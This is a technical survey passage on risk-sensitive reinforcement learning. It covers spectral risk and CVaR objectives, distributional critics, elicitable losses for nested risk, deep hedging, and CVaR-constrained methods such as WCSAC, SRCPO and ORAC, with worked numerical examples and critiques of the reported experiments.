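Other limits apply to any algorithm. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) proves a lower bound with a set of problems that differ only in which action, at which state and step, has a slightly higher chance of success than the rest. The agent needs many episodes to tell that action from the others, and it loses a little in every episode in which it does not take it.

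Some risk measures can't be learned from any fixed number of samples. Mortensen and Talebi prove this for any OCE whose utility is minus infinity for some losses. The worst case is one such measure, with a utility of 0 for surpluses and minus infinity for any shortfall. An agent that has seen a million safe transitions can't rule out a disaster with a probability of one in a billion, and under this measure that disaster would determine the policy's value.

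## How far have learning methods for spectral risk measures come?

Bäuerle and Glauner showed how to optimise a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of quantiles, when the transition probabilities are known. Their method searches over curves and is impractical beyond small problems. Newer methods train neural networks from experience. Some optimise the spectral risk of the whole return, using a network that predicts the return's full distribution. Others optimise nested risk, using a loss function from statistics. Both produce working agents in simulated trading and control tasks, but their guarantees are weak and results can vary a lot between training runs.

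### Predicting the whole distribution

An ordinary critic predicts one number for each state and action, the mean of the remaining return. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution, usually as a list of quantiles that each stand for an equal share of the probability. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) gives an example with ten quantiles: 7, 9, 12, 20, 21, 27, 30, 32, 39 and 46. The mean is 24.3. The CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the lowest two, which is 8. A spectral measure that puts half its weight on the mean and half on this CVaR is 16.15. Any other spectral measure can be computed from the same list, apart from the error introduced by using only ten quantiles.

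The critic learns from a distributional version of the Bellman equation, in which the return from now on has the same distribution as the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. After a reward r, each quantile θ predicted for the next state provides a target r + γθ. Quantile regression moves the current estimates towards these targets with unequal weights, as in the VaR estimate of Wang and colleagues. For the lowest of ten quantiles, which represents the 5% level, the weight is 0.05 for targets above the estimate and 0.95 for targets below it. QR-DQN, which Will Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains its critic this way but still picks the action with the highest mean return.

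### The error in per-step risk

Many methods with a distributional critic choose, in every state, the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR, because this requires almost no change to existing code. Moghimi and Ku, citing 2022 work by Lim and Malik, point out that the resulting policy optimises neither static nor nested risk.

The two-state problem from Hau and colleagues shows why, with one addition. Before the episode starts, the agent can now decline to play and receive 1 for certain. If it plays, it reaches state 2, which pays 10, or state 1, where it chooses between a safe 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At α = 0.7, the three kinds of agent behave as follows:

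| Agent | Value of playing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | 2.9 | Play, then take the safe action |
| Nested CVaR | 11.2 | Play, then gamble |
| Per-step CVaR | −7.1 | Decline |

The per-step agent would gamble in state 1 because it applies α = 0.7 afresh there. At the start, its critic correctly predicts the distribution of returns from this gamble, which has a CVaR of −7.1, so the agent declines. It misses the static optimum because it can't commit to the safe action, and the nested optimum because its critic passes back the actual distribution of later returns instead of their risk-adjusted value.

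### Learning the curve and the policy in turn

Moghimi and Ku's algorithm, QR-SRM, optimises the static objective. It builds on Bäuerle and Glauner's search over curves, restated in terms of returns. Each curve h is now concave and assigns a utility to each total return G. The agent maximises the average of h(G) plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy.

Moghimi and Ku avoid global optimisation by using the simple form that the best curve takes for a given return distribution. The curve's slope at any return is the weight that the weighting function φ gives to that return's rank. For CVaR, the slope is 1/α below the VaR and 0 above it. With a curve of this form, the extra term is zero, so only the average of h(G) remains.

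The algorithm starts with a guess at the return distribution and computes the curve h from it. It then holds h fixed while it learns a policy. The augmented state includes the discounted reward so far, s, and the current discount factor, c, and the agent takes the action that maximises E[h(s + cG)], where G is the remaining return. The critic trains as in QR-DQN apart from the larger state and this rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is good enough, the algorithm takes the new return distribution from the critic's estimate at the initial state, recomputes h and repeats.

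For a fixed curve, Moghimi and Ku prove that the policy approaches the best one. After k exact passes of the Bellman update, it falls short of the best policy by at most φ(0)·γ^(k+1)·G_max, where φ(0) is the largest weight and G_max is the highest possible return. For CVaR at α = 0.2, with γ = 0.99 and returns of up to 100, about 620 passes bring this bound below 1. The proof requires bounded, nonnegative rewards and a finite largest weight. For the version with a finite list of quantiles, it also assumes that the curve has only one best policy.

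Alternating between curve and policy has a weaker guarantee. No round lowers the objective, but the process can stop before it reaches the best policy. This happens in the earlier problem with a first reward of 0 or 20. At α = 0.5, if the algorithm starts with the policy that always takes the safe option A, the returns are 5 and 25, so the VaR is 5 and the curve bends at 5. The best policy for that curve still always takes A, so the CVaR stays at 5. If the algorithm starts with the policy that always takes the risky option B, the VaR is 10. The next policy then takes B after 0 and A after 20, which gives the best possible CVaR of 6.

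With CVaR alone, searching over every threshold avoids this trap. Moghimi and Ku consider a similar search impractical for a general spectral measure because it would require adding every quantile in the curve to the state.

### How the risk preference changes

The curve stays fixed during an episode, but the agent in effect applies a changing risk measure to the remaining return. For CVaR, only the risk level changes. The new level is the probability that the remaining return leaves the total at or below the original VaR, which is easy to estimate with a distributional critic.

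A mixture of CVaRs has several levels, and their weights change too. In one of Moghimi and Ku's examples, the objective is 0.7 times CVaR at α = 0.4 plus 0.3 times CVaR at α = 0.8. The first step leads to either a worse or a better state:

| | At the start | In the worse state | In the better state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the first CVaR | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Level of the second CVaR | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.7 |
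| Weight on the first CVaR | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The worse state occurs in 60% of episodes, and half of those are among the worst 40% overall, so the first level rises to 0.5. In the better state both levels fall, and the agent becomes more cautious to protect what it has gained.

The effective risk level can change a lot over time. In a simulated trading task, an agent trained for CVaR at α = 0.5 had an effective level of 0.17 after one step and 0.82 after eight. After ten steps the level was 0, because the agent had already earned more than the original VaR. Moghimi and Ku calculate these levels only to explain a finished policy, so they avoid the error in CVaR value iteration, which used similar levels to search for a policy.

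### Tests of QR-SRM

Moghimi and Ku tested QR-SRM on option trading, on trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average, and on Lunar Lander with wind. The last two tests included QR-DQN and a per-step CVaR agent. The table gives average results over several training runs, with every CVaR at α = 0.2:

| Agent | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR | Lander: mean | Lander: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
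| QR-DQN (mean) | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| QR-SRM, mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| QR-SRM, half of each | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |
| Per-step CVaR | 0.40 | −0.17 | 18.5 | −18.8 |

In the trading task, QR-SRM follows its objective well, and the mixture's results fall between those of its two components. The per-step agent does about as well on CVaR at α = 0.2 but has a lower mean. When Moghimi and Ku trained both agents for α = 0.5, QR-SRM had the better CVaR at that level, 0.27 compared with 0.14 for the per-step agent.

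The results for Lunar Lander are harder to interpret. The agent trained only for CVaR had a worse CVaR than the agent trained for the mean, and the mixture did best. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to blindness to success and suggest giving some weight to the mean. This is plausible, since optimizing the mean also rewards successful landings. But the standard deviation of the CVaR across runs ranged from about 15 to 32 for the agents in the table. QR-DQN and the first QR-SRM agent have the same objective, yet their CVaRs differ by almost 17, so differences of this size can arise without any difference in risk preference.

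### Continuous actions and fixed datasets

QR-SRM has to compare every available action, so it can't handle continuous actions such as a drug dose or a motor torque. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) removes this limit by adding an actor, a second network that learns the policy. The paper presents versions for stochastic and deterministic policies and adapts both to offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. The offline versions keep the policy close to the actions in the data, because the critic's predictions for other actions are unreliable.

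A particular policy gradient method provably finds the best policy for a fixed curve when the problem is small enough to store in a table. The augmented state must also take finitely many values, which requires episodes of limited length and a finite set of possible rewards. Alternating between updating the curve and the policy again gives steady improvement but may reach only a local optimum.

Most of their tests used a mixture of the mean and CVaR. In a simulator of HIV treatment, the mixture put 40% of the weight on the mean and the rest on CVaR at α = 0.1. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and an expert one got 100. The deterministic version had a mean of 100 and a CVaR of 54, while DSAC, an existing actor-critic method, had 88 and 31 with the same mixture applied per step. But the stochastic version had only 55 and 16, so the underlying algorithm mattered at least as much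 as the type of risk. A cleaner comparison on the trading task changed only the risk measure of the deterministic version, and per-step risk led to more conservative policies with lower average returns.

Offline results were mixed. On the HIV task, the risk-averse deterministic agent had a CVaR of 44, compared with 37 for its risk-neutral counterpart, TD3BC, and a higher mean. On three simulated robots with random penalties for speeding or leaning over, it improved CVaR for only one. For the one-legged Hopper, the mean fell from 68 to 54 and the CVaR from 57 to 43. Moghimi and Ku suspect that the lowest quantiles are too noisy, because few samples in a fixed dataset fall there.

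### A loss function for nested risk

Nested spectral risk needs no running total or curve, but it is hard to estimate. For nested CVaR of costs, the critic has to learn the CVaR of the sum of the next cost and the next state's value. One approach is to simulate many possible next steps from every state the agent visits and average the worst. This nested simulation is slow, and impossible with records of real markets or patients.

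Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that uses elicitability to learn from complete episodes alone. A statistic is elicitable if some loss function is lowest on average only at the statistic's true value. Squared error is such a loss for the mean, and the unequally weighted loss in quantile regression is one for a quantile. A network trained on this kind of loss can learn the statistic from one outcome per visit to a state, because it combines information from similar states.

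No such loss function exists for CVaR alone. At α = 0.5, a guaranteed cost of 5 has a CVaR of 5, and so does a cost that is 10 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. If a loss function's average is lowest at 5 for both distributions, it must also be lowest at 5 for an equal mixture of the two, but the CVaR of that mixture is 6.25.

VaR and CVaR together are elicitable, however. For positive costs, one of the loss functions that Coache and colleagues give simplifies to

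log e + (v + (y − v)₊/α) / e

where v is the estimate of VaR, e is the estimate of CVaR, and y is the observed outcome. (Their α is a confidence level, which is 1 − α here.) The term in brackets is the threshold formula, so its lowest average is the CVaR. The loss then becomes log e + CVaR/e, which is lowest when e equals the CVaR.

Coache and colleagues train one network to predict the VaR and another to predict how far the CVaR exceeds it. The outcome y is the observed cost plus the estimated value of the next state. The same approach works for any finite mixture of CVaRs, with one VaR estimate for each level.

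Coache and colleagues prove that sufficiently large networks can represent the nested risk of a fixed policy to any desired accuracy, though this doesn't guarantee that training will find such networks. In the proof, the combined error of the two networks can triple at each step back from the end of the episode, which amounts to a factor of about 530,000 over twelve steps. The method's actual error may grow more slowly, but they advise training the critic for longer when episodes have many steps.

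### A year of daily hedging

In *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, Zhang and Godin (2026) tested this approach on much longer episodes. An agent sells a one-year option on a basket of four bank stocks and trades the stocks on each of 252 days to offset its risk. The basket starts at 100 dollars and the option costs about 12 dollars. Some agents minimise nested CVaR, and others minimise the static CVaR of the final loss.

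The nested agents learned only after Zhang and Godin made two changes to the algorithm. Nested risk builds up over many steps, so the estimates grow and the loss function becomes flatter. With the logarithmic loss, multiplying the estimate by ten makes the curve a hundred times flatter around its minimum. They therefore divided the year into blocks, trained them from last to first, and subtracted a constant from the values in each block, which doesn't change the best actions because CVaR is translation invariant. The second change was to use separate networks for each day. When they left out either change, training tended to diverge.

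The table compares two agents trained at α = 0.05, in dollars. Zhang and Godin also tested them on options with shorter lives, without retraining:

| | Static agent | Nested agent, logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean profit, 12 months | 0.22 | −1.11 |
| CVaR of loss, 12 months | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| CVaR of loss, 6 months | 4.35 | 3.64 |
| CVaR of loss, 2 months | 4.63 | 3.58 |

The static agent was better at the task it was trained for, and the nested agent was better over shorter periods. Zhang and Godin take this as a reason to prefer time-consistent objectives. It's a good reason if the seller cares about losses throughout the year, or may need to hedge options of different lengths. It applies less to a seller with a fixed horizon, who could train a static agent for that horizon.

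The study also shows how extreme nested CVaR becomes over 252 steps. The critic estimated the nested agent's risk at 137 dollars, more than the initial price of the whole basket, while the static agent's CVaR on the same scale was about 16 dollars. A separate critic trained with nested simulation estimated the nested agent's risk at 150 dollars, so the faster method's estimate was about 8% too low. With a different loss function, the faster method's estimate was 30% too low.

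Zhang and Godin compared six loss functions. Those that stay sensitive to very large losses did better than the others at α = 0.05 and 0.025, but worse at 0.075 and 0.01. Zhang and Godin attribute the reversal at 0.01 to the scarcity of tail samples, which makes a sensitive loss function unstable. However, all runs shared one random seed, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is due to chance.

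The static agents also had trouble with extreme tails. The agent trained for the worst 1% of outcomes (α = 0.01) did worse on that 1% than the agent trained for the worst 5% (α = 0.05), with a CVaR at α = 0.01 of 9.42 dollars compared with 5.26.

### Missing guarantees and the choice of weights

None of these papers bounds how many episodes an agent needs or how far its final policy is from the best one. For static spectral risk, the proofs cover finding a policy for a fixed curve, with exact updates or small tables, but not finding the best curve. For nested risk, Coache and colleagues show what a neural network can represent but not what it will learn. The largest gap on the static side is the lack of an algorithm that reliably finds the best curve, and Moghimi and Ku name stronger convergence guarantees as a goal for future work.

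Choosing the weighting function is also still a matter of judgement. Acerbi treated it as expressing an investor's preferences, but the experiments suggest that it also affects how well an agent learns. A designer who cares only about the worst fifth of Lunar Lander episodes would naturally choose CVaR at α = 0.2, yet the agent that gave half its weight to the mean achieved a better CVaR than the one trained on CVaR alone. The weights that match a designer's preferences may therefore not be the best ones for training, and no theory yet explains how to get from one set of weights to the other.

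A practical alternative is to train several agents and compare their results. Moghimi and Ku did this for a portfolio of US shares, gold and cash. They trained agents on one dataset with different weights on the mean and on CVaR at α = 0.2, then tested them on the most recent fifth of a 20-year price history. On a scale where the expert policy scores 100, the risk-neutral TD3BC agent had a mean of 100 and a CVaR of 1. An agent with 20% of its weight on the mean had a mean of 85 and a CVaR of 31, and its largest fall in portfolio value was 15% instead of 24%. An investor can judge such outcomes more easily than a weighting function. But the agent trained only for CVaR had an average CVaR of 33 with a standard deviation of 41 between runs, so an investor could easily choose an agent that did well by luck.

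## How are tail-risk limits imposed on an agent that maximises expected reward?

A designer may be content with good average performance as long as rare failures do not cost too much. The agent's problem is then to

maximise E[G] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ ℓ

where G is the return, C is the cost return and ℓ is the limit. The objective is an ordinary average, so every episode helps the agent learn to earn reward. The difficulties of CVaR apply only to the costs, where the best action can depend on the cost so far and few episodes fall in the tail.

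However, accurate CVaR estimates matter more in a constraint than in an objective. An algorithm that underestimates every policy's CVaR by the same amount still ranks the policies correctly, but when CVaR is a constraint, the same error can make the agent exceed its limit.

### A threshold, a policy and a price

Chow and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2015 and came out in a journal in 2018, put the threshold formula for CVaR inside a Lagrangian:

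L = E[G] − λ( t + (1/α) E[(C − t)₊] − ℓ )

(They minimise an average cost, which is the same problem with the sign of the reward reversed.) The algorithm looks for a policy and a threshold t that maximise L, and a multiplier λ that minimises it.

Suppose that α is 0.05, the limit is 10 and the threshold is 8. In a batch of 100 episodes, eight have costs above 8, by 3 on average. The algorithm raises the threshold, because 8% of episodes exceed it and only 5% should. It also raises the multiplier, because the estimated CVaR is 8 + (0.08 × 3)/0.05 = 12.8, which is 2.8 above the limit. It then updates the policy, using all 100 episodes to compute the gradient for the average reward but only the eight above the threshold to compute the gradient for the penalty, each weighted in proportion to its excess over 8.

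The threshold moves fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, and the ratios between their step sizes grow without limit. For example, step sizes of k^(−0.6), k^(−0.8) and 1/k at update k meet the paper's conditions. After a million updates, the threshold's step size is then about 250 times the multiplier's. The threshold has time to settle near the VaR of the current policy before the policy changes much, and the policy has time to adapt to the current multiplier before the multiplier changes much. A proof can therefore deal with one quantity at a time and treat the slower ones as fixed.

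The proof shows only that the algorithm converges to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy or the threshold raises L and no change to the multiplier lowers it. A much better policy may exist, because the average return and the CVaR can have many peaks as functions of a policy's parameters. The search for the threshold can also get stuck, as described earlier. Even a perfect search would solve the constrained problem only if the multiplier version has the same optimum, which is a separate question about duality. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, a maximum episode length, and the existence of a policy that meets the limit with some margin.

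In this version the policy depends only on the current state, although the best policy also depends on the time and the accumulated cost. Chow and colleagues therefore develop actor-critic versions that add a running total of the cost to the state and, at the end of each episode, apply a penalty of λ/α for each unit of cost above t. A critic learns the value of each augmented state, so the policy can change after every step instead of after a batch of full episodes. These versions also converge to local optima. In a test on choosing online advertisements, the CVaR limit kept revenue in bad cases above the company's yearly target.

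### Predicting the tail with a critic

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues published in 2021, does not use the threshold. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions that reuses stored experience. A critic predicts the tail of the remaining cost from each state, and the policy maximises the expected reward minus λ times the predicted CVaR.

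The 2021 version predicts only the mean and variance of the remaining cost and treats its distribution as normal. The CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which is 2.06 at α = 0.05 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. Consider the earlier policy that has a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and zero in the rest. Its mean cost is 1 and its standard deviation is 9.95:

| Risk level α | CVaR by the normal approximation | True CVaR |
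|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.5 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 27.5 | 100 |

The normal approximation is close at one level but badly wrong at the other, where it understates the risk. Costs are far from normally distributed when they include rare disasters.

A 2023 version predicts quantiles instead, which removes this error but leaves another. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* that WCSAC computes the CVaR separately in each state and then averages over states. This average is usually lower than the CVaR of the whole episode. For example, suppose half of all episodes start in a state that leads to a cost of 0 and half in one that leads to a cost of 10. At α = 0.5 the true CVaR is 10, since the worst half consists of the episodes that cost 10. The CVaRs of the two states are 0 and 10, and their average is 5, so an agent with a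 limit of 6 would seem to satisfy it while actually exceeding it.

In tests by Kim and colleagues on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards, the quantile version of WCSAC earned the highest rewards but exceeded the cost limits, as one would expect from this error.

### Turning spectral risk into an average

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem with a method called spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO). It maximises the average reward under limits on the spectral risk of one or more costs. They start from Bäuerle and Glauner's search over increasing convex curves. For a fixed curve g, they define the sub-risk measure

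ρ_g(C) = E[g(C)] + ∫₀¹ g*(φ(u)) du

where φ is the weighting function and the integral is the curve's price, as before. This price does not depend on the policy, so the sub-risk is an ordinary average plus a constant.

Take a spectral measure with half its weight on the mean and half on CVaR at α = 0.2. Its curves have a single bend, at a threshold t, and the sub-risk is

E[ 0.5C + 2.5(C − t)₊ ] + 0.5t

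Suppose a policy has a cost of 40 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. Its mean cost is 4 and its CVaR is 20, so its spectral risk is 12. The sub-risk is also 12 with t = 0, but 14.5 with t = 10. Sub-risk is never lower than the true risk, and it equals the true risk for the best curve. If the limit is 13, using t = 0 shows that the policy is acceptable, while using t = 10 would wrongly rule it out.

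A policy that meets the limit for at least one curve therefore meets the true limit. The agent can look for the policy and curve that together give the highest average reward. Kim and colleagues call finding a policy for a fixed curve the inner problem and finding the curve the outer problem.

Keeping the curve fixed for the whole episode also corrects the averaging error. In the example with costs of 0 and 10, let t be 5 in both starting states. At α = 0.5, the threshold formula gives 5 for the first state and 5 + 2 × 5 = 15 for the second. Their average is 10, the true CVaR.

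### The inner problem

As in QR-SRM, the augmented state includes the current discount factor b and a running total, but here each type of cost has its own total e. After a cost c, the total becomes (e + c)/γ, so the discounted cost of the whole episode is b(e + Y), where Y is the cost still to come. A critic predicts the distribution of Y, and the risk value of the augmented state is the average of g(b(e + Y)).

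The advantage A of an action is the amount by which it raises this expected penalty compared with the policy's usual behaviour, divided by b. For any two policies π and π′, Kim and colleagues prove that

ρ_g(C under π′) − ρ_g(C under π) = E[A] / (1 − γ)

where A is the advantage under π, and the average runs over the augmented states and actions that π′ visits. Ordinary rewards obey the same identity. It compares any two policies, however different, and not only neighbouring ones. This is why the proof can reach a global optimum where the proof for the threshold method could not.

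The identity also gives a policy gradient for the update rule. If every sub-risk is within its limit, the update moves the policy towards higher reward, with a shrinking weight on the costs. If any sub-risks exceed their limits, it moves the policy to reduce those costs, with a shrinking weight on the reward. No Lagrange multiplier has to converge. The rule covers several earlier methods for average costs, including constrained policy optimization (CPO), which differ in how they set the weights.

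In their implementation, Kim and colleagues choose the weights by solving a small quadratic program at each update. When costs exceed several limits, the update leaves out the reward and reduces all of these costs together. When every limit is met, the update makes the smallest policy change that achieves the reward gain available within a set step size while keeping the predicted costs within their limits.

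The convergence proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with a margin η. Each update that reduces excessive costs moves the agent's policy closer to that policy by an amount proportional to η, apart from an error that shrinks faster than the step size. The starting distance is finite, so these updates cannot take up all of the training. Updates that raise the reward must therefore also accumulate. A similar argument with the best policy shows that the gap in reward between it and the agent's policy closes.

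### The outer problem

A general curve has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so Kim and colleagues replace the weighting function with a step function of M steps. This makes the risk measure a mixture of CVaRs and possibly the mean. The step heights fix the curve's slopes, leaving only M − 1 thresholds to choose. The best thresholds are the cost quantiles at the edges of the steps.

With M steps, the error is at most φ_max·c/M, where φ_max is the largest weight and c is the highest possible cost. If the largest weight is 5 and costs go up to 100, keeping the error to at most 1 requires 500 steps, about half as many as the points Bäuerle and Glauner's bound requires for the same problem. Kim and colleagues used five steps for general spectral measures, whereas CVaR needs only one threshold and no approximation. In this example, five steps would give a bound of 100, which guarantees nothing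 because it equals the highest possible cost, although the actual error may be much smaller.

Trying every combination of thresholds takes exponential time. With three constraints, four thresholds for each and ten candidate values per threshold, there are about 366 million combinations, each with its own best policy. SRCPO therefore uses a sampler, a probability distribution over the combinations. A combination's score is the average reward of its current policy minus K times the total amount by which the sub-risks exceed their limits. Updates to the sampler make high-scoring combinations more probable.

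In the simplest version, the probability of a combination is proportional to the exponential of a learning rate times its total score. With a learning rate of 0.01, a combination that always scores 1 lower than the best one is about 22,000 times less probable after 1,000 updates. Kim and colleagues prove that the sampler ends up choosing only optimal thresholds. The sampler can be trained while the policies are still improving.

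But the version in the proof updates a policy for every combination of thresholds in every round, so it still needs exponential computation. The practical version avoids this by using one neural network that takes the thresholds as input. Each episode uses thresholds drawn from the sampler, and what the network learns from them also affects its behaviour at similar thresholds. In this version, the sampler is a bell-shaped distribution with a small fixed spread, so most of the thresholds it draws are near its current estimate, and it could settle on a local optimum.

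### What the guarantee covers

The global optimum is guaranteed only for problems small enough to store in a table. The set of augmented states must be finite, which in practice requires episodes of limited length and a finite set of possible costs. The set of candidate thresholds must also be finite, so the result is the best policy for the thresholds on the grid and for the staircase version of the risk measure.

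The proof also requires a strictly feasible policy for the sub-risk at each combination of thresholds, which is a strong requirement. With a CVaR limit of 10, no policy can satisfy the constraint at a threshold of 12, because the formula gives at least 12 even for a policy with zero cost. The grid has to leave out such thresholds for the proof to apply to every combination.

Kim and colleagues tested SRCPO with neural networks on four navigation tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark and on two walking robots. They set limits on CVaR at α = 0.25. In the navigation tasks, the limits corresponded to an average cost of 0.025 per step, where each step in a hazard or collision costs 1. Each walking robot had three limits, on tilting by more than 15 degrees, sinking below a set height and the timing of its steps.

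The comparison covered five other methods with five training runs each. They included WCSAC, CVaR-CPO (which uses a threshold variable and a multiplier) and SDAC (which treats costs as normally distributed). In all six tasks, SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods that kept their costs below the limits. On one navigation task, it took an average of 9 hours 52 minutes to train, compared with 4 hours 44 minutes for CVaR-CPO and 14 hours 18 minutes for WCSAC.

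These results support SRCPO as a practical method, but they only weakly support the explanation Kim and colleagues favour, that only their method guarantees an optimum. None of the tasks met the conditions of the proof. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also removed the running totals from the inputs of SRCPO and CVaR-CPO, so the agents lacked the memory that the theory requires. The learning curves show the average cost per step, not its CVaR, so an agent could do well on this measure and still break the limit it was trained to meet.

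Kim and colleagues also compared risk measures on one navigation task. One alternative to CVaR, called Pow, weights costs by 4u³ at α = 0.25, so the worst outcome has a weight of 4 and the median a weight of 0.5. They chose risk levels that gave similar average costs and ran each trained policy for 500 episodes. The CVaR agent had the widest gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile, as one would expect given that CVaR weights all outcomes in the tail equally.

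### Why a tail limit discourages exploration

A tail-risk limit can also discourage exploration before the agent has found a good policy. In many tasks, an agent that does nothing incurs no cost and so satisfies any limit. To do better, it has to try actions whose costs it can't yet predict well. If the critic overestimates their tail cost, the penalty deters the agent from trying them, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct the critic. Under a tail limit, the penalty depends on the highest cost quantiles, which are the hardest to estimate.

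This resembles blindness to success but has a different cause. Here the reward from a success counts in full, but the agent may never try the path that leads to it.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by James McCarthy and three colleagues, demonstrates the effect in a version of the guarded maze. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. The CVaR limit is 5, with α set to 0.05. When the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is below 5, but its worst 5% of episodes cost 20. The long path is therefore the best choice that respects the limit. Some WCSAC agents never found it and took neither path to the goal. The paper attributes this to overestimates of the long path's cost.

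### Optimistic exploration

The remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), collects data with a separate exploration policy that favours actions that could plausibly have a high reward and a low tail cost. ORAC trains several critics from different starting weights and uses their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. For the reward, it adds a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions to the mean. For the cost, it subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each predicted quantile before computing the CVaR.

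Suppose two cost critics estimate the CVaR of an action as 4 and 8, and the limit is 5. WCSAC would use the mean, 6, and treat the action as too risky. ORAC subtracts the standard deviation, 2, from the mean to get 4, which is within the limit. It also reduces the weight on cost when this optimistic estimate is below the limit. Here the estimate is 1 below the limit, so a weight of 3 becomes 2. Once the agent has tried the action often enough for the critics' estimates to match, the standard deviation is zero and ORAC no longer lowers the estimate.

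The exploration policy has the same spread of actions as the trained policy, but its centre is shifted. A cap on the shift falls to zero during training. The trained policy and the multiplier still learn as in WCSAC, so ORAC uses optimism only to choose which actions to try.

With ten training runs per method, the number that ended on the long path was as follows:

| Probability of a guard | SAC with a limit on average cost | WCSAC | ORAC |
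|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 8 |

ORAC also had a faster reported average convergence time, at 230,000 steps compared with 308,000 for WCSAC when the guard appeared in 15% of episodes. But these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps, so the six successful WCSAC runs must have taken about 180,000 steps on average, fewer than ORAC's. When the guard appeared in 10% of episodes, successful ORAC runs were faster, averaging about 204,000 steps compared with 250,000 for successful WCSAC runs. So the clear benefit of optimism was reliability rather than speed. The designers also had to add a small bonus in one corner of the maze, because agents in early experiments did not explore the long path enough.

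The results on two Safety Gymnasium tasks are less clear. The limit on the CVaR of the cost was 10, and the table gives averages over ten runs, with each CVaR at the level used in training:

| Agent | Goal task: reward | Goal task: CVaR of cost | Button task: reward | Button task: CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
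| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

On average, ORAC met the limit in three of the four cases and WCSAC in one. However, most of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 0.5 to 3.7 for the rewards and from 1.5 to 5.4 for these CVaRs. An average of 10.0 with a standard deviation of 2.9 suggests that some of the trained agents exceeded the limit. The SAC agent had to keep only its average cost below 10 but averaged 15.5 and 19.7, so it is a poor example of what an average limit achieves.

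In CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings, the agent has to keep the indoor temperature comfortable while drawing little power from the grid. Power cuts happen at random, and the agent can prepare for them only by storing energy in a battery. WCSAC and ORAC both kept the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.05 below the limit of 720, at 700 and 703 respectively. ORAC had the better reward, −1,299 compared with −1,418, and violated the temperature limit less often during power cuts. The SAC agent's reward was −606, but its average cost of 773 was above the limit.

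In these larger tasks, both WCSAC and ORAC used Kim and colleagues' risk estimate, because the original WCSAC estimate can fail to produce policies that satisfy the limit. In the maze, training with the new estimate never led to the solution, so McCarthy's group returned to the original. They suspect that the new estimate, though less biased, makes optimisation harder.

ORAC doesn't make exploration safe, since an action that seems to have a low constraint cost under optimistic assumptions may turn out to have a high one. The paper suggests switching between optimism and caution during training as future work. The same four researchers have since published another paper on constrained risk-averse agents, *Conditional Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2026).

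### Other kinds of limit

Chow and colleagues also adapt their method to chance constraints, which limit the probability of a high total cost. The algorithm uses the limit ℓ as the threshold, so it does not have to search for one. They leave these costs undiscounted because a late failure in an engineering system is often as serious as an early one.

Yang, Jin and colleagues focus on the policy instead of the risk measure. The policies that kept most of their reward under tail limits in the earlier ten-step environment take a quantile level as an extra input, so the agent can react to its accumulated cost.

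In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues propose replacing the constrained problem with an unconstrained one that penalises the reward in augmented states. The limit can be on the average cost, VaR or CVaR. They argue that methods which convert a limit on whole episodes into limits on individual states depend on cost estimates, and so become either too aggressive or too conservative.

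*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the constraint but applies it to an expected utility. CVaR limits fit this form once the threshold is fixed. With α = 0.05, a limit of 10 and a threshold of 8, the CVaR limit holds if the average excess over 8, counting outcomes below 8 as zero, is at most 0.05 × (10 − 8) = 0.1. The method changes SAC so that the actor and critic receive an undiscounted running total, the critic predicts a distribution, and the actor maximises the expected utility under that distribution. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

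The method's main practical advantage is that a designer can try different limits without retraining the agent, because the limit is part of the initial augmented state. The paper leaves open whether there is a principled reason to prefer an undiscounted total to a discounted one, and it lists satisfying the limits more precisely as a goal for further work.

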